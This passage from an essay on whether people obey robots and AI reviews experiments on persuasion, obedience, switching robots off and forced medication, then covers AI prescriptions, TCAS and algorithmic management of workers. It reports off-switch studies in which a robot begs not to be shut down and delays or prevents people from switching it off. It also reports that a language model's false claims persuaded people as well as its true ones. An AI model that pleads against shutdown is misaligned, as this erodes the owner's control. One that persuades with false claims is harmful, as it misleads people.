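Language models can change what people do without the verbal prods or lab coat used in some obedience experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a text conversation. Some people talked to Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, and others to one of 18 professional fundraisers whose company had collected for the charity for seven years. A control group discussed another subject.

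Compared with the control group, the model raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. The model's increase was roughly three times as large, but the sums were small and came from a bonus people had just received. When the researchers contacted people again about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

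The researchers had told the model to explain what individual donations achieve. The same paper's experiments on political opinions suggest why a model might be good at this. The model made about 37 factual claims in a typical conversation, and the number of claims strongly predicted how far people changed their minds. When the researchers limited the model to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than elite debaters who had practised against it.

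This is persuasion rather than authority, since the model relied on the reasons it gave. A rough way to tell the two apart is to take the reasons away. If the model had written only "Donate your bonus now" and people had still given 21 pence more, that would look like de facto authority. The Nao gave people little reason to rename another thousand files beyond saying that the researchers needed more data, and nearly half of them carried on.

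Persuasion and obedience can be hard to separate in practice. People in the studies of political opinion were mostly unable to tell the model's true claims from its false ones, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. If people accept claims they can't check because they think the model knows a lot, they are treating it as a theoretical authority. Some persuasion also works through a series of small commitments, as Milgram's 15-volt steps may have done. People rated the model higher than the fundraisers on this technique, although the researchers warn that these ratings reflect how the conversation felt, not what the model did.

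A persuasive robot could be more of a worry for Ruth than a bossy one, which at least makes it obvious that she is being asked to give up her own judgement. The persuasive robot could give her a dozen reasons to take her tablet, two of them false, and leave her thinking that she had made up her own mind.

### Compliance without a duty

These experiments can show at most that robots have de facto authority, and counting who complied is not enough to show even that. Chang and colleagues showed 942 people online videos of a Pepper robot and then had the robot ask them to do things. Some saw it behave in ways meant to suggest unusual abilities, such as holding an open-ended conversation or noticing people without looking at them. This had a positive effect on compliance, but people also saw the robot as having less authority. A robot can therefore increase compliance without convincing people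 that it has any right to ask.

A better test of de facto authority would vary the instruction and ask people why they followed it. Suppose Ruth takes her tablets when the robot tells her to, but laughs and refuses when it tells her to wear a blue cardigan. She is probably using it as a guide to her medicine. If she also puts on the cardigan, and explains that the robot told her to, it has a good deal of de facto authority over her.

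Neither result would give her a duty. In the file-renaming experiment, the researchers had told people three times that they could stop whenever they liked, so nobody had a duty to work for the full 80 minutes. The researchers had given up any right to insist on it, so they had no such right to pass on to the robot. When the robot gave the instructions, 46% of people stayed, and when a human did, 86% stayed, though neither group had a duty to.

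In the shock experiment, the people who believed the shocks were real had a duty to stop, since they thought they were hurting someone who had only forgotten a word. Eighteen out of 20 people obeyed the robot. The other two refused at the eighth button, and they were right to do so.

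## Experiments and surveys on refusing robots and switching them off

Ruth can refuse her robot by ignoring it or switching it off. Researchers have observed people doing both, and they have asked others to judge robots that keep insisting after a person refuses.

### Resisting because the robot insists

Suppose Ruth is about to take her tablet when the robot says, "You must take your tablet now." She stops, because taking it no longer feels like her own choice. Psychologists call this reactance, the urge to resist or do the opposite when one's freedom to choose seems threatened. According to *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance*, reactance brings negative feelings and thoughts and may reduce compliance.

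*The Dominant Robot* (Roubroeks, Ham and Midden, 2010) reported that threatening robots cause reactance, especially when the robot's goals differ from the user's. Ruth and her robot have different goals at two o'clock, since the robot's goal is her health and hers is to stay awake for her friend.

In *When Artificial Social Agents Try to Persuade People* (2011), the same researchers gave people advice online about saving energy when using a washing machine. Some read only the text, some read it beside a still picture of a robot, and others read it with a short film of the same robot. Both groups who saw the robot felt more reactance than those who read the text alone. Controlling language also raised reactance, as it had in earlier research. "You could take your tablet now" should therefore meet less resistance than "You must", and the stronger wording doesn't give Ruth a stronger duty to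 obey.

A robot's presence can make people more compliant, as the obedience experiments suggested, but seeing the robot may also make them resent its advice more. Someone can do as a robot says and still dislike it for asking. The washing-machine result covers only how people felt as they read low-stakes advice, so it doesn't show how many of them would have obeyed.

### A robot in charge and a robot as helper

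Shane Saunderson, a roboticist at the University of Toronto, was interested in care homes where residents refuse meals or medication. He told Hopkin, in *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick*, that a carer may have to sit with such a resident for 10 to 20 minutes, explaining why the meal or medication matters. A robot doing this job would have to be persuasive.

Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, tested whether putting a robot in charge makes it more persuasive, using Pepper, the humanoid robot from the Polish file-renaming experiment. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, the sample was 32 people aged 18 to 41, half of them in each condition. In one condition, Saunderson ran the session and introduced Pepper as a helper. In the other, Pepper was the experimenter, and participants found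 nobody else in the room.

The tasks tested attention and memory. In one, people heard a list of directions, such as up, left and down, and had to work out where on a grid the directions led. They gave a first answer, Pepper suggested another, and they then gave a final answer. The researchers measured how much people changed their answers after Pepper's suggestion.

By this measure, Pepper was about 60% persuasive as a helper, with both men and women. As the experimenter, it was about 25% persuasive with men and 45% with women. The researchers had expected Pepper to be more persuasive as the experimenter, because people usually find a human authority more persuasive than a human peer.

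Besides Pepper's role, the two conditions differed in whether another human was in the room. People with the robot experimenter were alone with it, and many were visibly uncomfortable for the first minute or two, which might have made them less willing to take advice from anyone. Steven Novella, in NeuroLogica Blog's *Will We Respect a Robot's Authority?* (2021), suggests repeating the experiment with a human in Pepper's place. That would show whether people distrust any experimenter who also offers hints. The evidence for a difference between men and women is weaker still, since only about 16 people had Pepper in charge and only some of them were men.

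Pepper also controlled money, rewarding correct answers in one round and penalising wrong ones in another. Its suggestions had more influence when it offered rewards. University of Toronto Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* describes the rewards round as coming first. If so, people may have relied less on Pepper in the penalties round partly because they had already practised the tasks.

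To explain the result, Saunderson and Nejat suggest that people may not have accepted the robot as a legitimate authority, may have found it domineering, or may have felt that it threatened their autonomy. Some participants called the robot in charge "inhuman" and "creepy", according to Cosmos' *Beware the robot bearing gifts*. Those words fit all three explanations, so they don't help us choose between them.

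People in the experiment obeyed a robot in charge. They came in and sat down when Pepper told them to, worked through its tasks, and all finished the study. But they were less willing to accept its opinion about the answer. Giving Pepper authority seems to have made people treat it less as an expert, without stopping them from following its practical instructions. If Ruth's family told her that the robot was now in charge of her medicines, she might keep taking the tablets but stop believing what it said about her blood pressure.

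People find it easier to ignore a robot in public. *Predicting humor effectiveness of robots for human line cutting* describes earlier work in which a robot told people off for looking at their phones while walking. Many ignored it, and people who ignore robots this way tend to say that the matter is trivial. They might have given a human steward the same excuse, so it has little to do with robots.

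### Hesitating at the off switch

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play Mastermind, a code-breaking game, for eight minutes with an iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. The iCat gave some people good suggestions and others poor ones. It either asked politely whether it could make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn.

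Participants knew from the start that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter told them over a walkie-talkie to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on. As they turned the dial, its speech slowed, like that of the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

All 38 people in the final analysis switched it off, but some took much longer than others. The average times, in seconds, were:

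| | Insistent robot | Polite robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions | 11.8 | 17.7 |
| Good suggestions | 15.3 | 34.5 |

Bartneck and colleagues conclude that people hesitated because a clever, agreeable robot seemed more alive. They also warn that the groups were small, with 8 or 11 people in each. People may have delayed for half a minute for other reasons, for example because they had enjoyed the game with a clever robot and wanted to hear what it would say next. Because the robot begged in every condition, the experiment can't show what difference the begging made.

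Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, varied whether the robot pleaded to stay on. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and was polite and businesslike with others. The experimenter then said over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half of them, the robot cried, "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not get light again.

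Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this plea left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who did not hear it. Those who switched it off despite the plea waited ten seconds on average, about twice as long as people whose robot did not plead. Whether the robot had joked with people beforehand made no clear difference to how many left it on. People hesitated longest when a businesslike robot pleaded with them, waiting 14.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.2 seconds for the chatty one. The researchers suggest that an emotional outburst didn't fit people's impression of a businesslike machine. Individual times varied widely, so a few very long pauses may account for much of the gap.

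People who left the robot on gave several reasons. Some felt sorry for it. One woman wrote that Nao had said "he does not want to be switched off", and another said that she had the choice. Others were curious whether it would keep talking, were surprised by what it had said, or worried about doing something wrong with the equipment.

Few of these reasons concern authority. Someone who leaves a robot on out of pity is responding to what she thinks it feels. The woman who mentioned the robot's wishes comes closest to treating its words as a reason in themselves, but she seems to have been respecting a wish rather than following an order.

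The experimenter's words may partly explain why 13 people spared the Nao when nobody spared the iCat. Bartneck's experimenter told participants to switch the robot off, while Horstmann's gave them the option. Many people still heard the option as a request. Participants rated it 2.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice). So some of those who switched the Nao off may have been complying with the human on the loudspeaker. A robot's plea seems to have little effect when a human insists. In a version of Milgram's experiment described in the same paper, the learner was a robot, and every participant went up to 450 volts when the experimenter told them to, although they felt sorry for the robot.

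At home, nobody would be telling Ruth to press the switch. The off-switch game treats her decision as a judgement about the robot's plan, so a robot that could dissuade her by pleading would make the switch less useful. But we can't assume that a plea would work on three owners in ten. The students had known the Nao for ten minutes and had no particular reason to want it off, whereas Ruth might be tired of its reminders after six months. Attitudes also seem to matter, since the plea made no clear difference to how long people with strongly negative views of robots hesitated.

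### A nurse with orders to use force

In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2022) asked what people think of a robot that medicates a patient by force. They gave people a story set in 2035, in which a patient refuses some medicine and the supervising doctor has told a nurse to make sure that the patient takes it. The nurse knows that the medicine is not absolutely necessary. Depending on the version, the nurse is a human or a robot, and either medicates the patient by force or leaves the patient alone.

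Participants rated the nurse's conduct on ten items, such as whether it was necessary, morally right or inhumane. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores for better conduct. They ran four experiments with this story, each with different participants. The last column shows how much lower the robot scored than the human when the nurse used force.

| Participants | What else varied in the story | Robot's shortfall |
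|---|---|---|
| 135 visitors to a library in Espoo, Finland | Nothing | 0.97 |
| 981 people online | The nurse was good at the job, or kept making mistakes | 0.58 if good, 0.68 if not |
| 267 visitors to a library in Helsinki | The patient was alive the next day, or had died | 0.56 if alive, 0.70 if dead |
| 500 people online | The order came from a human doctor or an AI doctor | 1.44 |

People generally rated the robot nurse as highly as the human nurse when the nurse did not use force on the patient. They objected more to the robot only when it used force, so they weren't simply marking it down for being a robot.

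In the second experiment, people judged a robot that forced medicine on someone more harshly than a human nurse who did the same, even when the story described both as excellent at their work. Expecting the robot to make mistakes therefore does not explain the harsher judgment.

In the same experiment, people preferred that a human nurse follow the doctor's order and medicate the patient by force if she kept making mistakes, but that she disobey if she was good at her job. This resembles Raz's argument, since a nurse with poor judgement may do better to rely on a doctor's. But people still preferred that a robot leave the patient alone, even if it kept making mistakes.

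In the third experiment, people approved less of whatever the nurse had done if the patient died, even though the story attributed the death to a sudden illness and didn't connect it to the nurse's decision. According to the University of Helsinki's account in Medical Xpress' *Can robots have morals?* (2022), they also held the human nurse more responsible for the patient's fate than the robot nurse. People condemned the robot's conduct more but held it less responsible, perhaps because they thought it should never have had the job.

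In the last experiment, people gave their highest approval to a robot nurse that disobeyed an AI doctor. Of these studies, this one came closest to testing whether people see a machine's order as a reason to obey, but the order was given to another machine, not to the patient. Laakasuo and colleagues compare the experiment with a 2019 study by Malle and others, in which people found it more acceptable for an AI than for a human to disobey a military order to carry out a lethal strike.

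### What the stories leave out

The results fit Ho's view that interference by a robot is harder to justify than the same interference by a human, but they don't show that he is right, because most people could share a mistaken intuition. They also don't test his reason, which was that a robot has no goodwill towards the patient. Researchers could test it by describing one nurse who forces the medicine on the patient out of concern and another who does it to finish her shift on time. If people judged the indifferent nurse as harshly as the robot, lack of care would be a good explanation for the results. If they judged her as leniently as the caring nurse, being human would seem to be enough to make the interference easier to justify.

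It also matters that the patient in this story could recover without the medicine, which makes force hard to defend whoever uses it. Laakasuo and colleagues mention a 2020 study by Vanderelst and Willems in which people generally disapproved of care robots that violated a patient's autonomy. Their ratings varied with the patient's condition, such as acute schizophrenia or slightly poor eyesight, and with what the robot did, such as repeating a request or giving the medicine by force. We therefore can't use people's anger at a robot that holds Ruth down to infer what they think of one that asks her a second time.

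The stories concern whether a robot may use force. Someone could think a robot must never touch an unwilling patient and still believe the patient ought to do as it says. Readers also only imagined the tablet and the robot. People behaved quite differently in the staged fire than in earlier computer simulations, and readers' answers about a robot in 2035 may be an equally poor guide to what they would do with a real one at home.

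### Care-home residents and a robot's owner

Before the experiments, an anthropologist working with Laakasuo and colleagues read the forced-medication story to 30 people aged 69 to 97 living in nine care homes in southern Finland. A nursing robot was much more relevant to their lives than to those of most online survey respondents.

The most common reactions were aversion and fear, mainly about the patient's loss of control. Many residents thought about this so intensely that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Those who still managed most daily tasks themselves felt more threatened. A few who needed the most care supposed they would get used to anything, but that kind of acceptance can hardly count as permission.

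The interviewer also asked participants how they would feel if the nurse were human. Some thought that would be worse, because a human would know what she was doing to the patient. Many others said they could at least ask a human nurse to explain herself, or to check with the doctor what the order meant. A 91-year-old woman wanted a nurse or doctor behind the robot "before I would start living by what the robot instructs".

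Two-thirds of the residents held the doctor or the robot's programmer responsible for the forced treatment. Many weren't sure who was ultimately responsible, but they were firm that the robot wasn't. When the nurse was human, about half held her responsible.

Older people may also obey a robot without accepting it. Goldie Nejat, Saunderson's co-author, told Popular Science that older adults in her research often do everything the robot asks and say they enjoyed it, but add that "the robot's not for me". She thinks they don't want to admit they can no longer manage alone, though they may simply mean what they say.

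A robot can also refuse a patient's order. The Open Roboethics Institute's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?* reports a poll with 325 responses, which Robohub also published in *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015). In one case, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic whose doctor has advised her to stop drinking, can't fetch things for herself and tells her care robot to bring her a drink. In the other, Jack, a severely obese 42-year-old who has had a stroke, asks his robot for junk food.

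More than three-quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey the patient at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else owned it. Almost half of those who said a patient's own robot should *always* obey said a robot belonging to someone else should *never* obey. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents were evenly split. At least some of them must have based their answers about the cases on ownership while denying that it should matter, so their answers depended partly on how the question was worded.

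A hospital that owns Emma's robot may have a say in what the robot fetches, just as a neighbour may refuse to buy her whisky, but that doesn't give the hospital the right to decide what Emma drinks. Because she can't get to the cupboard herself, though, the robot's refusal would have almost the same effect as an order not to drink. One respondent suggested that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey. Another suggested that the patient and doctor go through its programming together, which would at least let Emma decide in advance what kind of refusal she was willing to put up with.

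Few of the poll's respondents are likely to have been in Emma's position, and people who choose to answer questions about robot ethics may not think like the general public. A much larger and more representative poll would be better evidence of public opinion, but it still couldn't settle whether Emma's robot may refuse her or whether Ruth should obey her robot.

### Why people resist

People may resist a robot because they feel it is taking away a choice, because they doubt that it is right, or because its instructions don't come from someone who cares about them. They may also dislike being watched or find the robot annoying. Some of these reasons have stronger evidence than others.

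Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* summarises an experiment at Drexel University. Pepper's mistakes reduced people's trust in it and their reliance on it, whether or not it used social gestures. Exploratory results suggest that people may have taken its mistakes more personally when it was more expressive.

| Reason for resisting | What researchers found | What is still conjecture |
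|---|---|---|
| Lost choice | Controlling language raised reactance, and care-home residents feared losing control | That this is why Pepper persuaded fewer people when it was in charge |
| Doubt about accuracy | Pepper's mistakes reduced trust and reliance | That people expect mistakes from robots that haven't made any |
| No care behind the order | Residents described the robot nurse as cold and lacking empathy | That this explains the harsher judgements of robots that use force |
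| Privacy | None of these studies tested it | That people refuse or switch off robots that report on them |
| Annoyance | Reactance includes negative feelings, but none of these studies measured annoyance by itself | That repeated reminders wear people down even when they don't feel threatened |

Another reason the residents gave was that a patient can't ask a robot to justify itself or to find out what the doctor meant. This complaint may be weaker now that language models can answer questions quite fluently. But an explanation from the machine wouldn't satisfy the woman who wanted a nurse or doctor behind it.

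Ruth's family would need to know which reason she had before trying to change her mind. If she dislikes the word "must", they can change the wording. If she has caught the robot in several mistakes, she is right to be wary, and a pharmacist should check the robot's record. If she has started hiding missed doses because the robot calls her daughter, gentler wording won't help, and they should ask her whether she wants those calls.

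Ruth refused at two o'clock because she wanted to be awake when her friend came at three, a reason that isn't in the table. She would have said the same to a human nurse.

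## Instructions from machines in use: medicine, aircraft and work

Some patients have already lived with a robot much like Ruth's. For *Using Robots at Home to Support Patients With Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* (2018), Broadbent, Garrett and colleagues recruited 60 people as they left a New Zealand hospital after treatment for a disease that obstructs the airways. They assigned half the patients a robot called iRobi for four months. It reminded them to use their inhalers, take their tablets and do their exercises. The other half had their usual care. Both groups used inhalers that electronically recorded each puff.

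Like the Andersons' robot, iRobi could bring in a human. If a patient missed more than three doses in a row, the system alerted a physiotherapist, who would phone the patient about it. The physiotherapists only watched the system from nine to five on weekdays, so a patient who stopped taking doses on a Friday evening would not get a call before Monday.

Patients with the robot took 48.5% of their prescribed puffs, compared with 29.5% in the other group. But the robot group had more illnesses and more past hospital stays, and once the researchers adjusted for this, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The adjusted results were consistent with anything from an increase of about 43 percentage points to a decrease of about 2. Each group had 15 hospital admissions for breathing problems. The robot group spent 50 days in hospital and the other group 65, a difference that could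 easily be due to chance.

Even the patients who had a robot missed about half their puffs, according to the inhaler records, which gives some idea of how often people ignored it. Of the 25 people interviewed afterwards, 19 liked having the robot and six didn't, including three who returned it early. One said it "drove me batty", another felt "policed", and a third complained that it told them to take medicine they had already taken. Half of the robots had technical problems. The people who disliked the robot tended to be those who already took their medicine reliably, so they would have had little need for its reminders.

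It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the robot. The review *Digital remote maintenance inhaler adherence interventions in COPD* reports that the robot group had reminders and calls from physiotherapists, while the comparison group had neither. In one case a physiotherapist noticed that a patient had used a reliever inhaler more than 30 times in a few minutes, rang the patient and got the medicine changed. A cheap sensor and the same physiotherapist might have done as well. Another patient had help from a grandson, who came to announce that "the robot needed me".

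### Pill bottles and voice assistants

Much larger trials of simpler devices have been disappointing. In the REMIND trial, which Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues published in 2017, more than 50,000 people who had been missing doses received a pillbox, a bottle cap with a digital timer, a strip for marking off each day's dose, or no device. None of the devices improved adherence.

The HeartStrong trial, from the same year, tested something closer to what Ruth's robot does when it telephones her daughter. Kevin Volpp and colleagues gave electronic pill bottles to about 1,000 people who had recently had a heart attack, and entered them in a lottery that paid out only if they had taken their medicine. Patients could also choose a friend or relative for the system to notify when they missed doses. After a year, these patients had taken their medicine no more reliably than about 500 patients with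 ordinary care, and had returned to hospital about as often.

Two small trials of AI assistants had better results. In 2017, Daniel Labovitz and colleagues tested a phone app that used the camera to check that stroke patients had swallowed their blood thinners. The trial had only 28 patients, but blood tests suggested that everyone who used the app was taking the drug properly, compared with half of the others. In 2023, Ashwin Nayak and colleagues at Stanford studied 32 people with diabetes and gave half of them a voice assistant that told them how to adjust their insulin, following rules set by clinicians. Those with the assistant took about 83% of their doses, compared with 50% for those without it, and many more of them got their blood sugar under control within eight weeks.

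Users of the insulin assistant learned the right dose from it, which they couldn't have learned from a timer on a bottle. This is theoretical authority, and it may explain why they followed the assistant's instructions. But the trial had so few patients that a larger one could produce quite different results. The blood-thinner app mainly watched people, which is harder to ignore than a beep but also more intrusive. None of the devices in these trials gave patients a duty to take anything. The patients had all agreed to take part and could drop out.

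### AI systems that renew prescriptions

An AI system can also affect which medicines people can get. In January 2026, Utah announced that the company Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. State and federal law don't normally let AI programs handle prescriptions, but according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived those rules and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

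Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes an AI system that reviews a patient's past prescriptions and asks her clinical questions after she shows that she is in Utah. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or, if it is uncertain, refers her to a doctor. The service began with about 190 drugs, excluding painkillers, ADHD medicines and injections, and charged $4 per renewal.

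The system doesn't order the patient to take her medicine. She asks for the renewal, and if it is granted she can still choose not to take the tablets. The system has more power over her when it refuses a renewal, because she then has to wait for a doctor. The pharmacist doesn't have to accept the system's decision either, and can refer any AI renewal to a doctor at the company.

During the first five months, Doctronic's doctors still checked the system's decisions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At these rates, for every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals and a doctor would disagree with about 65. That is a lot for a system meant to work without a doctor, although a disagreement doesn't show that the AI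 was wrong or that anyone would have been harmed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that Doctronic rated the disagreements it reported early in the pilot as carrying at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". The sample was small and the doctors worked for the company, so the independent review that the state has begun should be better evidence.

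Doctors in Utah objected to how the state had handled the agreement. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, as the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledged the next day. The state continued the pilot but later removed two drugs from the list.

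In October 2026, Utah went further and let an app from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne. The app scores photographs of the patient's face and picks from eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors will check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, prescriptions for the next 400 patients afterwards, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

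To move from one stage to the next, Nolla's system must agree with the reviewing doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a case it should have passed to a doctor, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Doctronic's 91% would not have met the 95% requirement, though the two systems do different jobs. Utah has sensibly started with medicines that are unlikely to do serious harm.

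### Who answers for an AI prescription

Every AI prescription in Utah carries a doctor's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a licensed doctor approves each refill, directly or through a protocol doctors set for the system. The companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves, and patients keep all their usual legal remedies.

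The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for operating the service. The company also agrees to cover any claims against the two state offices that signed the agreement. The state has promised not to enforce certain rules of professional conduct, but it hasn't endorsed the product and can end the agreement at any time.

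A patient who gets the wrong drug has a company to sue and a doctor whose name is on the prescription, which is much better than the railway station with nobody to complain to. It is less clear what the name will mean once doctors stop checking every case. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and a doctor reviews 100, the other 900 carry the name of someone who may never have seen them. The doctor is then responsible for them as the head of a laboratory is responsible for its test results. That responsibility can be real only if the doctor sees the system's mistakes and can stop it.

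If Ruth used such a service, she would know from the doctor's name on the box whom to ask about side effects, but the name wouldn't oblige her to take the tablets.

### The machine that pilots must obey

Airline pilots have a duty to follow certain instructions from a machine. Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, usually called TCAS, which sends radio signals to nearby aircraft about once a second. It uses their replies to calculate each aircraft's distance and altitude, and how soon it will be at its closest.

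If another aircraft is getting too close, TCAS first announces "Traffic, traffic", so that the pilots can look for it and get ready. If the danger continues, the system tells them what to do, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. It may say "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend", and a display shows how fast. Pilots should begin to respond within about five seconds. When both aircraft carry the system, the two units exchange messages so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

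On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was doing the work of two while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled part of his collision warning and the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't get through to him. German investigators later reconstructed the last 50 seconds:

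| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller told the Tupolev again to descend |
| 22 | TCAS told the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster |

One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. Another answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew also descended, following their own TCAS, and the aircraft collided at about 35,000 feet. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died, many of them schoolchildren.

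The controller's instruction was late, but if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would probably have passed beneath it. The controller didn't know that TCAS had instructed the Boeing's crew to descend too, because his screen didn't show its instructions.

The Tupolev crew had no clear rule to follow. The investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's own manual described following the controller as the more important protection against a collision. A similar conflict had already led to a near miss in January 2001, when the crew of one of two Japan Airlines jets followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of TCAS's instruction to climb. The violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

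In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, changed its procedures. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if a controller has told them to do the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports that it is following TCAS, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. European Union law contains the same rule. United States regulations let pilots follow TCAS instead of a controller's instruction.

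### Why the pilots' duty is defensible

The machine's skill is only part of the explanation. Pilots would need a rule about whether to follow the controller or TCAS even if neither were better. Suppose both sources always sent one aircraft up and the other down. Two crews would be safe if they followed the same source. But if one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, and the two sources chose independently, the aircraft would move in the same direction half the time.

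Giving the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) priority over the controller makes sense because it updates aircraft positions faster than the controller's radar and sends instructions directly to both cockpits. It also doesn't depend on a tired controller noticing two dots on a screen. Giving the controller priority would probably have led to worse results.

Like the rule of the road, this case suits Raz's theory. A pilot who stops to weigh up the machine's instruction loses time she can't spare, and may do the opposite of what the other crew is relying on. She has a duty to follow the instruction, but she owes that duty to the people on both aircraft and to the authorities that made the rule, not to the machine.

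TCAS also has a very narrow task. It deals only with nearby aircraft and only tells pilots to change or limit how fast they climb or descend. It doesn't choose the destination or decide whether the flight is worth making, and everyone agrees that a collision is bad. Engineers can therefore test it on huge numbers of simulated encounters, and investigators can examine real ones. After Überlingen, engineers improved how the software reverses its instructions when another aircraft moves the wrong way.

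Obeying a mistaken TCAS instruction also usually does little harm, because the aircraft moves only a few hundred feet from its assigned height for less than a minute. The exceptions are clear enough for a pilot to apply quickly. A warning that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground takes priority over TCAS.

People also remain responsible for the system as a whole. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of Skyguide, which ran the Zurich control centre, of negligent homicide.

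Ruth's tablet has almost none of these features. She has hours to decide, and deciding differently from her neighbour won't cause a collision, so even a robot as accurate as TCAS would still be giving her advice.

### Work assigned and timed by software

Software gives far more instructions at work than in cockpits. A ride-hailing app offers a driver a trip and gives her a few seconds to accept it. The app then sets the fare, suggests the route and asks the passenger to rate her. In a 2021 case about Uber's drivers in London, the UK Supreme Court said that drivers who turned down too many trips received a series of warnings and, if they didn't improve, the app locked them out for ten minutes. A driver whose ratings stayed too low could lose her account.

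In Amazon's warehouses, workers carry scanners that record each item they handle. Software can use the scans to calculate how fast someone works and how long they have gone without scanning anything, which Amazon has called "time off task". In 2019, The Verge published a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon explained that the system could generate warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon said that supervisors could override it. According to the letter, about 300 people were dismissed from one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in just over a year.

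The robot supervisors in the laboratory could only ask people to rename more files. An employer's software can reduce someone's pay or end her job, so her compliance is even weaker evidence that she accepts its authority. For example, a driver who takes a bad trip at midnight may just need the money.

Whether a driver has a duty to accept a trip depends on her agreement with the company. Ride-hailing companies have generally insisted that their drivers are independent contractors. If that were true, a driver would have no duty to take a particular trip, just as a plumber hired to mend a boiler has no duty to do other jobs. The company can't easily claim an employer's right to give orders while denying that it is an employer. The UK Supreme Court treated Uber's penalties for refusing trips as one sign of its control over drivers, and decided that they were "workers", who are entitled to the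 minimum wage and paid holidays.

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Algorithms and Autonomy*, discuss Uber's treatment of drivers under the heading of "agency laundering". The phrase fits a manager who makes a decision through software and then talks as if the software had made it. A driver told that "the system" has closed her account should ask who set the rule it applied.

### How workers get round the software

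Workers have found many ways to avoid instructions without openly refusing them. In 2019, a Washington television station reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport were all switching off their apps shortly before flights landed. The software registered a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and the drivers then switched their apps back on. In 2020, Bloomberg reported that people delivering for Amazon near Chicago had hung smartphones in trees outside pick-up points, apparently because the software offered jobs to the closest phone.

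DoorDash delivery workers organised a campaign called #DeclineNow, which urged others to turn down any order that paid less than $7. They reasoned that if enough people refused, the software would have to offer more. Workers can bargain over pay this way only because the app lets them decline orders. Refusing works best in groups, since an order that one driver declines alone just goes to another.

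In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases brought by several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court found that the human involvement in most of these cases was little more than symbolic, and it ordered Uber to explain the decisions to the drivers.

Regulators have also acted on warehouse monitoring. At the end of 2023, the French data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million, partly over an indicator that flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Amazon disputed the findings. In California, a law in force since 2022 requires warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and bans quotas that leave no time for meals, rest or the toilet. The state fined Amazon $5.9 million under this law in 2024, and Amazon contested that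 fine too.

### The new rules on automated management

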